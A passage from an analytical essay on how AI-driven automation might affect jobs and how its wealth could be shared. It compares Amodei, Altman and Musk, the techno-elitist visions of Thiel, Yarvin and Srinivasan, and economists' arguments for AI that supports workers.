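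Timing is a harder problem. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei suggests that AI might make an economy grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year. Even at 20 per cent, output would take about 13 years to rise tenfold. After two years it would be 44 per cent higher, and the same method would then give each adult only about $6,300 a year. People who lost their jobs early would need some other support for much of those 13 years.

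### Altman's plans for sharing the wealth

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed a way of sharing the wealth from automation. He predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero and that power would shift from workers to owners. He thought most people would end up worse off unless governments changed their policies.

He hoped that falling prices would help. The title extends a rule of thumb about computer chips to the whole economy, so that the price of housing, education, food and clothing would halve every two years. If robots built a house from nearby materials using solar power, it would cost little more than hiring the robots, and robots made by other robots would be cheap to hire. His example assumes that the family already owns the land, because robots can't increase the supply of land.

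Land was accordingly one of the two things he wanted to tax. Large companies would each year give an American Equity Fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in cash. The fund would make a yearly payment of money and shares to every adult citizen. Altman took American companies to be worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double within a decade and allowed for a 15 per cent drop caused by the taxes themselves:

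($50 trillion + $30 trillion) × 2 × 0.85 × 2.5% ÷ 250 million adults = $13,600

Altman put the figure at about $13,500 a year. In 2021 that was just above the official poverty line for one person, $12,880. If prices halved every two years for a decade, that sum would buy what $432,000 bought at the start, so the plan's generosity depended mostly on the price forecast.

The transition plan in *Moore's Law for Everything* would bring the tax to its full rate only once GDP had grown by 50 per cent after the law passed. This would make the tax easier to introduce, but people would wait longer for full payments if AI took jobs before it raised output. Altman's goal was to create the fund. He predicted that the price of labour would collapse, and he accepted this without proposing to prevent it.

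Altman has since changed his mind several times about what form the payment should take. In a 2024 podcast interview, *In conversation with Sam Altman*, he wondered about giving everyone a share of computing power to use, sell or donate. Rajan (2026), in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, quotes him telling the comedian Theo Von that he used to be excited about basic income but would now prefer "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that by May 2026 he no longer believed fixed cash payments alone would be enough and favoured shared computing power or a public wealth fund. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2021 fund would also have given people shares.

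The amounts have changed much more. Fortune (2026) reported in June that President Trump planned to meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion. Gooya News (2026), a Persian-language site that carried the story, adds that Altman wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to give up the same percentage. He modelled the idea on Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted a one-off 50 per cent tax on the shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, thought the offer far too small.

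OpenAI's 5 per cent would come to $158 each if divided among 270 million adults. At a 4 per cent return, that would pay about $6 a year, which is too little to replace anyone's wages and roughly a two-thousandth of what Altman projected in 2021. The stake could start a public fund, which would grow if OpenAI gained value or other companies contributed. But it is a single transfer, whereas the 2021 tax would have moved more than a fifth of every large company's shares to the public within ten years.

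Altman has also softened his predictions about jobs. In May 2026 he said that AI would not lead to a global "jobs apocalypse", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). In *AI for Human Agency*, OpenAI predicts double-digit economic growth and expects people to create new opportunities for themselves with its tools. Yet on the December podcast Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and talked about models becoming much smarter than people. If both predictions are right, people will keep finding paid work that much smarter machines either can't do or don't do more cheaply. This is possible, but it is very different from his 2021 forecast that the price of much labour would approach zero.

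### Musk's universal high income

Elon Musk makes bigger promises than Altman, with less explanation. Knight quotes his prediction that work will be optional in less than 20 years, and perhaps in as few as 10. Musk has compared having a job in that world to growing vegetables at home when the shops sell them. He also predicts that everyone will have a "universal high income" and that poverty will disappear, so nobody will need to save. He plainly welcomes this future, and it is also partly a goal for him, because Tesla is developing humanoid robots to do the work.

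Robots and AI are supposed to supply the goods, and Musk proposes cheques from the federal government so that people can buy them. In a post that Rajan quotes, he calls the cheques the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He doesn't give an amount there, name a tax or explain who would own the robots. If "high" meant $100,000 a year for each adult, the cheques would cost $27 trillion a year, or nine tenths of US output in 2025. Like Barnett and colleagues, he therefore needs output to rise enormously first.

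The government could create the money instead of raising it in taxes, which would normally push up prices. But Musk guessed in late 2025 that within about three years output would grow faster than the money supply. If the money supply grew by 20 per cent and output by 50 per cent, and people spent money at the same rate as before, prices would fall by a fifth. If output grew by only the usual 2 or 3 per cent, the same increase in the money supply would cause rapid inflation.

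Musk's remark about saving contradicts Hanson, who urged people to acquire assets before machines took their jobs. Relying on it is risky, because people who saved will have given up only a few comforts if Musk is right, while people who saved nothing will have no income if robots take their jobs and no payments replace their wages.

Musk repeated the promise outside the White House on 29 September 2026, when he said that superintelligence and robots would give everyone better medical care than he gets now. Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, records that a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that jobs had always changed, citing the people who once filled whole buildings calculating bank interest by hand. Hilotin (2026), in the Gulf News report *Elon Musk*, says that Musk expected AI to increase demand for human labour.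 This is hard to reconcile with sending cheques to people who lose their jobs to AI, unless he thinks the new jobs will come first and disappear later.

### Amodei's warnings

Dario Amodei also predicts that machines will be able to do almost everything, but he treats the loss of work as a harm. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. He repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but agreed with critics that AI was probably not yet displacing workers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years if progress continues at its present rate.

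Amodei explains why earlier machines did not cause lasting unemployment. When a machine takes over 90 per cent of a job, the worker can do the remaining 10 per cent ten times as often, which raises output tenfold and may raise pay. Eventually machines do nearly all of the job and people move to other industries. About 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and their descendants found work in factories and offices.

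He would "bet pretty strongly" against the same thing happening with AI, because it is improving too fast for people to retrain and affects many similar professions at once. A graduate who can't find a job in finance would normally try consulting or law, but AI is learning all three, and will probably be good at whatever new jobs appear. It also tends to overtake weaker workers before stronger ones, and retraining can't easily make up for lower ability. He fears that these weaker workers could become an "underclass" with very low wages or no work.

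The remaining 10 per cent of the job may not last either. AI companies measure what their models do badly, collect examples and train the next model on them. Amodei mentions the early image generators that drew hands with too many fingers. Many people thought the flaw was permanent, but engineers soon fixed it. This is his best argument, because the reassuring history of automation depends on machines leaving gaps for people to fill. It is weaker for tasks where success is hard to measure, because engineers have less data to train models on.

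He disputes several arguments that work will survive elsewhere. Powerful AI could help design and control robots, so physical jobs may be safe only for a while. He doubts that enough customers will insist on a human touch to employ nearly everyone, and says his sister found Claude's bedside manner better than that of her care providers. He also doubts that comparative advantage will save jobs, because if machines are thousands of times more productive, dealing with a person could be more trouble than their work is worth.

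Amodei's public tone has varied. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, noticed a change in May 2026, when Amodei was using the argument about the remaining 10 per cent to reassure people. Four months earlier, he had explained why he did not expect that argument to hold. In June he wrote that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The next month Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reported that AI had so far had no significant effect on the American labour market, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year, which is hard to reconcile with the early part of Amodei's range but is compatible with the end of it.

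Amodei says he does not want what he predicts. In his June essay he called lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and said that people should do everything they can to minimise or prevent it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the essay, plans for three levels of unemployment. At about 5 per cent, the government would pay for retraining and for wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. At 10 per cent, it would expand unemployment benefits and might pay firms to replace workers more gradually. At unprecedented levels, it would need new taxes to support a large share of the workforce, perhaps through a basic income or public ownership of shares. Anthropic also committed $350 million for policy research and a fellowship programme.

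This plan is more detailed than anything Musk has offered. Barnett and colleagues assume that democracy will ensure redistribution, and argue that the rich have little influence over politics since governments already tax them heavily. Amodei does not share that assumption. He worries that people lose political influence when the economy no longer needs their work, and that a few people with fortunes in the trillions could control policy.

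But Anthropic also sells the technology that Amodei expects to replace workers. He says the company encourages customers to do more with the staff they have, but admits that any competitive AI company must also serve some customers who want to cut staff. In its policy framework, Anthropic argues that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to those that do not. This is a good reason for rules that apply to every company, but by continuing to compete, Amodei accepts the risk of an outcome he calls dangerous.

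Amodei's warnings continued through the autumn. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) described three levels of disruption that Anthropic had outlined for the American job market. In November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported his warning that AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a milder claim than his 2025 warning about half of them. In December, he said that risks to employment might limit how quickly American companies deploy AI, but that the industry should not pause unilaterally (*Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*, EconoTimes, 2026).

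## Techno-elitists who would give power to the most capable

Amodei worries that people will lose political influence once the economy no longer needs their work, whereas techno-elitists think most people already have too much. In their view, a small number of exceptionally able people create most new wealth and technology, and majorities get in their way by taxing and regulating them. Some want these people to be free to leave, and others want to put them in charge.

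The claim about wealth owes a lot to venture capital. In *Zero to One* (2014), a book about start-ups, Peter Thiel describes a "power law" under which the best investment in a successful fund earns at least as much as all the others together. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. If one grows a hundredfold, two triple in value and 17 fail, the fund turns $100 million into $530 million, $500 million of it from one company. Investors who repeatedly see such results may well conclude that a few founders matter enormously. But the figures only show which companies made money for investors, not how much each company's success depended on its employees, earlier inventors or public funding, and they have no bearing on who should govern.

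### From the Californian Ideology to the cognitive elite

In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron (1995), media theorists at the University of Westminster, attacked an early form of this outlook. They gave that name to a mix of "cybernetics, free market economics, and counter-culture libertarianism" that they found in Wired magazine. Its followers expected computer networks to weaken governments and free individuals to trade as they liked. Barbrook and Cameron accused them of dreaming of a paradise "inhabited solely by liberal psychopaths". Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, interviewed Barbrook decades later and found him ambivalent about California, a milder view than the essay's.

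Barbrook and Cameron borrowed the term "virtual class" for the engineers, programmers and other skilled workers at the centre of the new industry. Managers could not replace these workers with machines or discipline them on an assembly line, so they paid them well, let them set their own pace and hired them on fixed-term contracts. The workers' privileges depended on their being hard to replace. Those privileges look less secure now that, by Amodei's account, AI does most of the programming at the big AI companies.

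Barbrook and Cameron also wrote that rich white Californians depended on darker-skinned workers to pick their crops and look after their children, and hoped to escape this dependence by inventing mechanical servants. They compared these Californians to Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves and installed a "dumb waiter" in his house to reduce his contact with them. They thought the hope was false because people would always have to invent, build and maintain the machines. That argument is less convincing now that AI companies are trying to automate all three. They explain motives by analogy and offer little evidence that researchers took up AI to avoid dealing with servants.

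Two years later, in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the American investor James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of The Times, made a forecast based on a similar outlook. They argued that governments can impose heavy taxes only while wealth stays within their reach. They predicted that once talented people could earn their living online and keep their money in encrypted digital currency, they would settle wherever taxes were lowest, and governments would have to court them like customers. Davidson and Rees-Mogg called these people the "cognitive elite" and imagined them living among ordinary citizens "like the gods of myth".

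Income tax brings in about half of US federal revenue, and the top 1 per cent of earners pay about 40 per cent of that tax. If they all left and took their incomes with them, the government would lose about a fifth of its revenue. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected welfare states to collapse under this kind of pressure. They predicted that people of modest skill in rich countries would lose their benefits and much of their pay, and that many would turn to nationalism. Their book offers these people little help because its advice is for readers who hope to be among the winners.

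Digital currencies arrived, but the collapse did not happen. Public social spending across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, rose from about 17 per cent of output in 2000 to about 21 per cent in 2022.

### Thiel, Land and the wish to leave

Thiel wrote a preface for the 2020 edition of *The Sovereign Individual*. In his 2009 essay for Cato Unbound, he traced his pessimism about voters back to 1920. He admired the American depression of 1920–21 because it was sharp but short and ended without large-scale government intervention. He called the 1920s the last decade in which one could be "genuinely optimistic about politics", and partly blamed "the vast increase in welfare beneficiaries" since then. The essay mentions people who depend on public money only as voters who stand in the way of free markets. Thiel wants to get away from them, but he doesn't propose to take away their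 votes or let them starve. He thinks the future may depend on "a single person" who builds the right technology.

Thiel leaves out that the boom of the 1920s ended in the worst depression the country has known, which gave voters a good reason to want a welfare state. American incomes have also grown about as fast since then as they did before. He was more careful about his escape routes, admitting that freedom on the internet might be "more imaginary than real" and that he did not expect people to settle space before the second half of this century.

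Nick Land turned Thiel's doubts about democracy into a much harsher attack in "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012), a series of online essays whose title became a name for the neoreactionary movement. He wrote that for committed neoreactionaries democracy is not merely doomed but "is doom itself". He argued that politicians buy votes with other people's money until none is left. He preferred a state in which residents had no vote but could leave, as a customer leaves a shop. Land, who regards humans as temporary hosts for capital, has no plan for people whose work nobody needs. Towards the end of the series, he imagines a few people redesigning their own biology until they become a separate species.

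### Yarvin's corporate state and its wards

Land took the idea of government as a business from Curtis Yarvin, a software developer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. In "Patchwork" (2008, reprinted by Cave Complex in *Patchwork, A Reader*), Yarvin proposed breaking the world up into small states, each owned by a company. In his example, a company called Friscorp owns San Francisco. Its shareholders appoint a "Delegate" who has total power over the city, but a majority of them can dismiss the Delegate at any time.

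Yarvin relies on cryptography to stop the Delegate from seizing the city. The shareholders jointly hold a key, which they must use regularly to renew the Delegate's authority. If they don't, the security forces' weapons lock. Such a key can be divided so that, for example, at least 51 of 100 holders are needed to reconstruct it. Yarvin gives residents no such protection. Friscorp promises to keep them safe and let them leave, but no court can enforce the promise. It tracks everyone's movements, though it doesn't care what they think. Residents are supposed to be safe because they are customers, and Friscorp would lose them if it mistreated them.

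Yarvin noticed that this protection fails for people who bring in no money. Friscorp would sell the homes of the poor to richer residents, and other cities would have no reason to accept the people it had evicted. He calls people "wards" if they can't earn a living, have no guardian willing to take responsibility for them, and aren't wanted by any other city. He writes that the most profitable option would be to turn wards into biodiesel for the city's buses, then adds, "Okay, just kidding." He says he wants "a humane alternative to genocide" that would remove unwanted people from society without the moral stigma of killing them. He proposes to "virtualize" them by keeping each ward in permanent solitary confinement, in a sealed cell with a virtual-reality system that provided "a rich, fulfilling life in a completely imaginary world".

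Quoting only the biodiesel passage misrepresents Yarvin. He calls virtualization drastic and unlikely, because he expects charities or individuals to adopt wards first. In the next instalment he writes that nobody in a sane society would become diesel or "be allowed to starve to death for lack of productive earning power". In his account, concern for its reputation would restrain the company, private charity would support the poor, and the state's founders could give shares or bonds to pensioners and good causes.

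Yarvin's proposal is still grim in full context. Adults who accepted charity would legally be treated as children and would have to obey their guardians. The plan keeps the sealed cells for anyone whom nobody adopts ("If all else fails, there's always the honeycomb"). His best idea is to give people shares, which resembles Hanson's and Altman's proposals. But a pensioner in San Francisco today can vote or go to court if the government stops paying her. Neither would help her in Yarvin's city, because he insists that nobody can enforce a promise against a sovereign company.

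Yarvin also assumed that wards would be rare. He expected no more than a few thousand in San Francisco, whose population he put at 750,000. If machines did all paid work, as many AI founders predict they will, nearly everyone without property would meet his first condition, being unable to earn a living. The residents would no longer be profitable customers, so the company would have a financial reason to remove them as well as the power to do it.

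Rosenberg (2026), in *Reactionary Bricolage*, argues that Yarvin is original in combining anti-democratic theory with a "computational understanding of society". This may help explain why he treats poor people as an engineering problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, the blogger Scott Alexander grants that Yarvin's early design was great "at least as speculative fiction". He complains that Yarvin now uses it to reassure people about President Trump, who has adopted none of the safeguards it called for.

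### Srinivasan's network state

Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wants founders to start new countries by recruiting citizens online. His plan in *The Network State* (2022) begins with "a highly aligned online community with a capacity for collective action". Its members would pool their money to buy land in many places, link these settlements through the internet, and eventually ask existing governments to recognise the network as a state. A public census stored on a blockchain would prove the community's population, income and property holdings.

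Srinivasan's plan is gentler than Yarvin's, because members join voluntarily and nobody evicts a city's residents. He also allows for communities built around almost any moral purpose, so one could choose to support members who didn't work. But a community that wanted to impress other governments with its income would gain little by admitting people who had none. People without an income would mostly remain citizens of the countries that members had left, and those countries would have fewer taxpayers.

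### Exit, competence and the record of founders

The best argument for exit applies to ordinary people as well as to the rich. In the lead essay of the Cato Unbound issue that Thiel wrote for, Patri Friedman of the Seasteading Institute argued that experimental communities would put competitive pressure on existing governments. A government whose citizens can easily leave has to treat them better, and other governments can copy whatever works. East Germany shows how powerful exit can be. About three million people left before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and when Hungary opened its border in 1989, so many others left that the regime fell within months.

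East Germany's rulers built the Berlin Wall because they needed the workers who were leaving. A government that relied on machines instead might be glad to see its workers go, and other governments might refuse to let them in. Exit would then protect investors and a few famous scientists but do little for an unemployed driver. The economist Albert Hirschman also pointed out in 1970 that the first people to leave a failing school or railway are often those who would have complained most effectively, so the service can get even worse for those who stay.

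Techno-elitists also argue from competence. Shareholders can dismiss a bad chief executive within days, while voters may wait years and often know little about policy. Founders can pursue an idea long after a committee would have given up. In 2009 Thiel complained that rockets had improved only modestly since the 1960s. SpaceX, whose first three launches had failed, was landing and reusing its boosters within a decade. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations and most of the rest went to consumers. If that is even roughly right, successful founders have benefited other people far more than their fortunes suggest.

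The founders also had government help. NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract in December 2008, when the company was close to running out of money. Barbrook and Cameron argued in 1995 that the computer industry relied on the state. They wrote that IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the US Defense Department asked for one, and that California's free-market chip companies readily joined a state-sponsored cartel when Japanese firms threatened them. This public money weakens the founders' claim to owe nothing to the majority, who paid for it. Their achievement is still real, since other companies had government contracts and did not build reusable rockets.

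Success also depends on luck. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which about 14,000 people could listen to 48 unknown songs online and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided some participants into eight separate groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The best songs, as judged by people who saw no download figures, seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but a song in between could be a hit in one group and a flop in another. Markets for new technology probably behave similarly, because people often choose a product that others already use. A founder's success is therefore some evidence of ability, but it does not show that nobody else could have done as well.

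Even brilliant founders might govern badly. The fund in the earlier example made a large profit although 17 of its 20 companies failed. Citizens live under one government at a time, so they need it to avoid disaster, and they need a way to remove it if it doesn't. Diehl's *The Rise of Anti-Liberalism in Tech* cites Musk's management of Twitter as an example of unaccountable power, because he suspended journalists and changed the rules without a transparent process. The essay is a polemic with little evidence, but the example is fair, and people who disliked Musk's decisions could at least leave Twitter. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Rulers who need votes have a reason to feed people who have nothing to sell, and techno-elitists would remove that reason.

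Techno-elitists also don't agree on how to identify the most capable. Success in business, test scores and programming skill would each select different people. Yarvin has claimed that white people inherently have higher IQs than black people, and a ruler who believed this could use it as an excuse to exclude millions of people without testing their ability.

### Long hours for some and no work for others

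In *Magicians of the Twenty-first Century*, Crandall, Brown and McMahon studied speeches, interviews and writings by Musk and Thiel. They argue that Silicon Valley treats work "as something to be eliminated in its mundane forms" but glorifies it when it serves a grand mission.

Musk is their clearest case. In 2014 he told graduates of the University of Southern California to work "every waking hour", reasoning that someone who works 100 hours a week gets twice as much done as someone who works 50. (The economist John Pencavel found that British munitions workers in the First World War produced little more in 70 hours than in 56.) Musk has also said that spending time on a beach sounds "horrible" and that he would "go bonkers". He now predicts that work will be optional for everybody, so he is promising other people a life he says he could not stand. He could still choose to work, but the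 work he praises matters because other people need the results, and in a fully automated economy they wouldn't need the results of his work.

Musk praised hard work but did not support giving factory staff more bargaining power. In February 2017, while employees at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, were trying to unionize, he sent an email denying that they were overworked, underpaid or unsafe. He promised them a party, a roller coaster and free frozen yogurt. Crandall and colleagues ask whether his praise of hard work includes a janitor who cleans the bathrooms at Tesla's Gigafactory in Nevada. They also cite a 2016 survey of 18 technology companies, which suggests that many employees believed in the mission themselves. Staff at SpaceX and Tesla were the most likely to say both that their work improved the world and that it was stressful.

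Thiel fits the argument less neatly because he argues that computers should complement people rather than replace them, since people can decide which new problems to work on. Still, by Crandall and colleagues' count, workers appear in only four places in *Zero to One*, and the only perks Thiel thinks a start-up must offer are health insurance and a mission its staff believe in. Crandall and colleagues chose the two men because they are so visible, which means the study describes the industry's ideals better than the opinions of its typical manager.

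A person can admire absorbing work and want to abolish drudgery without hypocrisy, and many office cleaners would agree. The double standard is that an engineer who automates cleaning removes a dull task and keeps a salary, while the cleaner loses the income along with the task. Engineers may soon be in the same position. *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026) describes Anthropic employees who talk about life after work during 80-hour weeks and leave AI agents running overnight.

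### The "permanent underclass"

By 2026 many people in the industry had a phrase for this fear, the "permanent underclass". According to Sun, a writer who lives among AI researchers in San Francisco, the theory is that people have only a few years left to build wealth before AI and robots fully replace human labour. The rich would then own the machines, everyone else would live on welfare, and nobody would be able to move from one class to the other. Americans began using the word "underclass" in the 1960s for factory workers whom automation had left behind. Moneywise, citing The New Yorker, traces the new fear to an influential essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee.

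The phrase "permanent underclass" is partly a joke. Silicon Valley meme accounts use it, and part of the humour is that people with six-figure salaries worry about belonging to an underclass. But many of them mean it. The investor Deedy Das described a "deep malaise" about work in a widely shared post, and wrote that young people in particular bring up the permanent underclass. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder, told Sun that his peers saw this year as a "last chance to be a part of the innovation". Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for a podcast, reports that almost every AI researcher she asked for advice for an ordinary 17-year-old said they had no idea.

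Sun found no one who admitted to wanting an underclass, but some people plan to stay out of it themselves by earning as much as they can before the chance disappears. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her that people take AI jobs they find distasteful because they expect few other opportunities to make money. If enough people reason this way, more talented people join the effort to automate work, which helps bring about the outcome they fear. Sun also writes of executives who boast in disappearing messages about the jobs they intend to automate. These executives plan to cut jobs, but they may not want the people who lose them to stay poor.

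Sun says that people in the industry who were gloomy in private "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". Her interviews were informal, so they cannot establish how common the fear is. She adds that most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* that the investment firm a16z, which Marc Andreessen co-founded, rejects the forecast outright. At a fundraiser in San Francisco in February, the Democratic pollster David Shor told AI workers that people "don't want to be members of the permanent underclass" and suggested that his party campaign on the issue.

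A programmer can fear falling into the underclass without sharing Yarvin's belief that owners should rule, and may think it would be deeply unjust for owners to keep everything.

### Powerful founders who do not share the doctrine

Wealth and influence do not make someone a techno-elitist. Altman's 2021 plan relied on an elected government to tax companies like his and distribute the proceeds. Amodei wants laws that would bind his own company. Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, told Sun that whether AI creates a permanent underclass is "basically a societal choice", and hopes that society will pay for many more teachers and nurses. Larry Page's suggestion of "safe places" to try out new technology was a request for room to experiment. Even Musk, who opposed the union at Tesla, has proposed a direct democracy for Mars.

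These founders can still exercise power that nobody voted to give them, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did when they set out to build machines that can do most jobs. But a founder who accepts democracy has to obey when a legislature decides otherwise, although he may spend heavily to influence the decision. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that spent more than $2 million on advertisements against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who wants to tax AI and pay the money to Americans. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports Bores. Both sides were trying to win an election, the kind of politics that Thiel gave up on in 2009 but had returned to by 2016, when he spoke at the Republican National Convention.

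## Critics who want machines to support human work

Peter Thiel believes computers should complement people, as do economists who have far more faith in democracy than he does. These economists think engineers could build machines that make workers more useful, but that too many are trying to replace workers instead. Humanists and trade unionists also want machines to support workers, for their own reasons, and some computer scientists think machines are unlikely to replace workers quickly.

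### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a human in written conversation. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks researchers have since focused too much on imitating people. In *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022), he contrasts automation, where a machine does what a worker already does, with augmentation, where it helps the worker do something new.

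Whether a machine replaces a worker or helps her affects how hard she can bargain. Suppose a repair brings in $500 and requires a trained mechanic. She can hold out for a good part of the $500. Once a machine can do her share of the work for $40, her employer has no reason to pay her more than that, although the repair still brings in $500. If the machine instead helps her do three repairs in the same time, and the price stays the same, the firm takes in $1,500 and still needs her.

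Brynjolfsson extends this reasoning to politics. Most useful knowledge used to exist only in people's heads, where nobody could buy it outright or gather it in one place, so power was spread out. But once knowledge is digital, a company can own and copy it. He accepts that a fully automated economy could share its output widely, but people living on their share would "depend precariously on the decisions of those in control of the technology". He calls this a trap because people who had lost their bargaining power would have no way to regain it. This objection applies to Altman and the founders of Mechanize, who would replace wages with dividends or government payments.

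He also thinks that building machines to imitate human work is a poor way to make a society rich. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and free clay pots, but their medical treatment would still have included bloodletting. Most of the value people have created since then came from new goods and services. This is a good argument against machines that only copy existing jobs, but it is weaker against the machines that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build, because a machine that automated research could also invent new medicines.

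Brynjolfsson's modern example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of just replacing cashiers with robots. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) questions whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and undertested. The criticism of the example is fair, since Amazon mostly augmented its customers rather than its workers. Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining still holds, but acting on it requires a way to tell which machines will leave workers in a strong bargaining position.

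### Choosing what technology does

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, MIT economists who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that people choose the direction of technology, though usually only a few get to choose. Early British textile factories greatly increased output, yet weavers' earnings fell by about two thirds in the early nineteenth century. Wages recovered only later, when railways, offices and other new industries needed new skills.

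Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, classify technologies by how they affect the value of expertise. Expertise must be both useful and scarce to be valuable. American air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both prevent collisions, but almost anyone can learn the crossing guard's job within three days.

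| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper | Uncertain, because higher output may lower prices |
| Makes machines better at their present tasks | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Takes over workers' tasks | Robot that installs cable | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood-oxygen meter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
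| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks | Rises |

Acemoglu and colleagues consider only the creation of new tasks unambiguously good for workers. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. A tool can also help workers by removing an obstacle. In 2024, a Chinese delivery platform gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that converted between speech and text so that they could phone customers. These couriers' reviews caught up with those of other couriers, whom they then outperformed.

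One reason companies may not want such tools, even if they are useful, is that skilled workers who are hard to replace can claim a share of the profits. Suppose a firm has $100 to divide and its workers get $40. A machine that reduced the total to $90 and the workers' share to $10 would make the firm less productive, but the owners' share would rise from $60 to $80. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame AI companies for building what cost-cutting managers want to buy, and the AI field for treating AGI as its highest goal.

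The US tax code also favours machines over workers. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective tax on labour at 25.5 per cent and the tax on software and equipment at 5 per cent, down from about 20 per cent in 2000. In a 2020 paper, Acemoglu and two co-authors calculated that, while this imbalance lasts, the best tax on automation would be 10.15 per cent. A company would then replace a person doing a $100 task only if a machine could do it for less than $89.85. The tax is meant to stop "so-so automation", which displaces workers but saves hardly any money. It would not stop a machine that halved the cost of a task. In their model, the tax raises employment by 1.14 per cent and labour's share of income by 1.93 percentage points, which would reverse about a third of the decline in that share in the US between 1981 and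 2016.

Governments can also steer technology through what they buy and fund. Public insurance pays for 43 per cent of American health care. In 2009 Congress voted to pay hospitals that adopted electronic records and penalise those that didn't, and within a decade their use rose from about 10 per cent of hospitals to nearly all. Many doctors have complained ever since about the typing they require, so a government can spread a technology without improving the work.

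The economist Joshua Gans sees a contradiction in the idea of pro-worker AI. In *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, he points out that a tool that spreads a skill also makes it less scarce, and so less valuable. Universal schooling did this to reading and writing, yet people don't consider schools bad for workers. He also doubts that anyone can predict which tools will assist people and which will replace them. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, adds that the effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions. On the left, Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) welcomes Acemoglu's aims but finds his proposals too vague.

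Gans is right that officials would struggle to pick the right tools. But his objection is much weaker against the tax proposal, because officials could tax people and machines equally without predicting anything.

### The case for self-government

Acemoglu also makes a political argument. In a Twitter debate collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he said that if AI will shape everyone's future, its direction is "for democratic institutions to decide". *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) had already warned that the pursuit of autonomous machines tends to concentrate power in "an engineering elite".

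Humanists go further and hold that people should govern themselves even if a machine could do it better. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a big AI laboratory who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently, and benevolently if all went well. He said this was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports such a handover, but Williams (2026) rejects this denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*.

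Humanists argue that making decisions together is part of a good life as well as a means to good results. A colonised people, for example, can reasonably want independence even if colonial administrators would collect taxes and maintain drains better than a government of their own. The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a related complaint in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), that talk of "superhuman" AI leaves out what is most important about being human.

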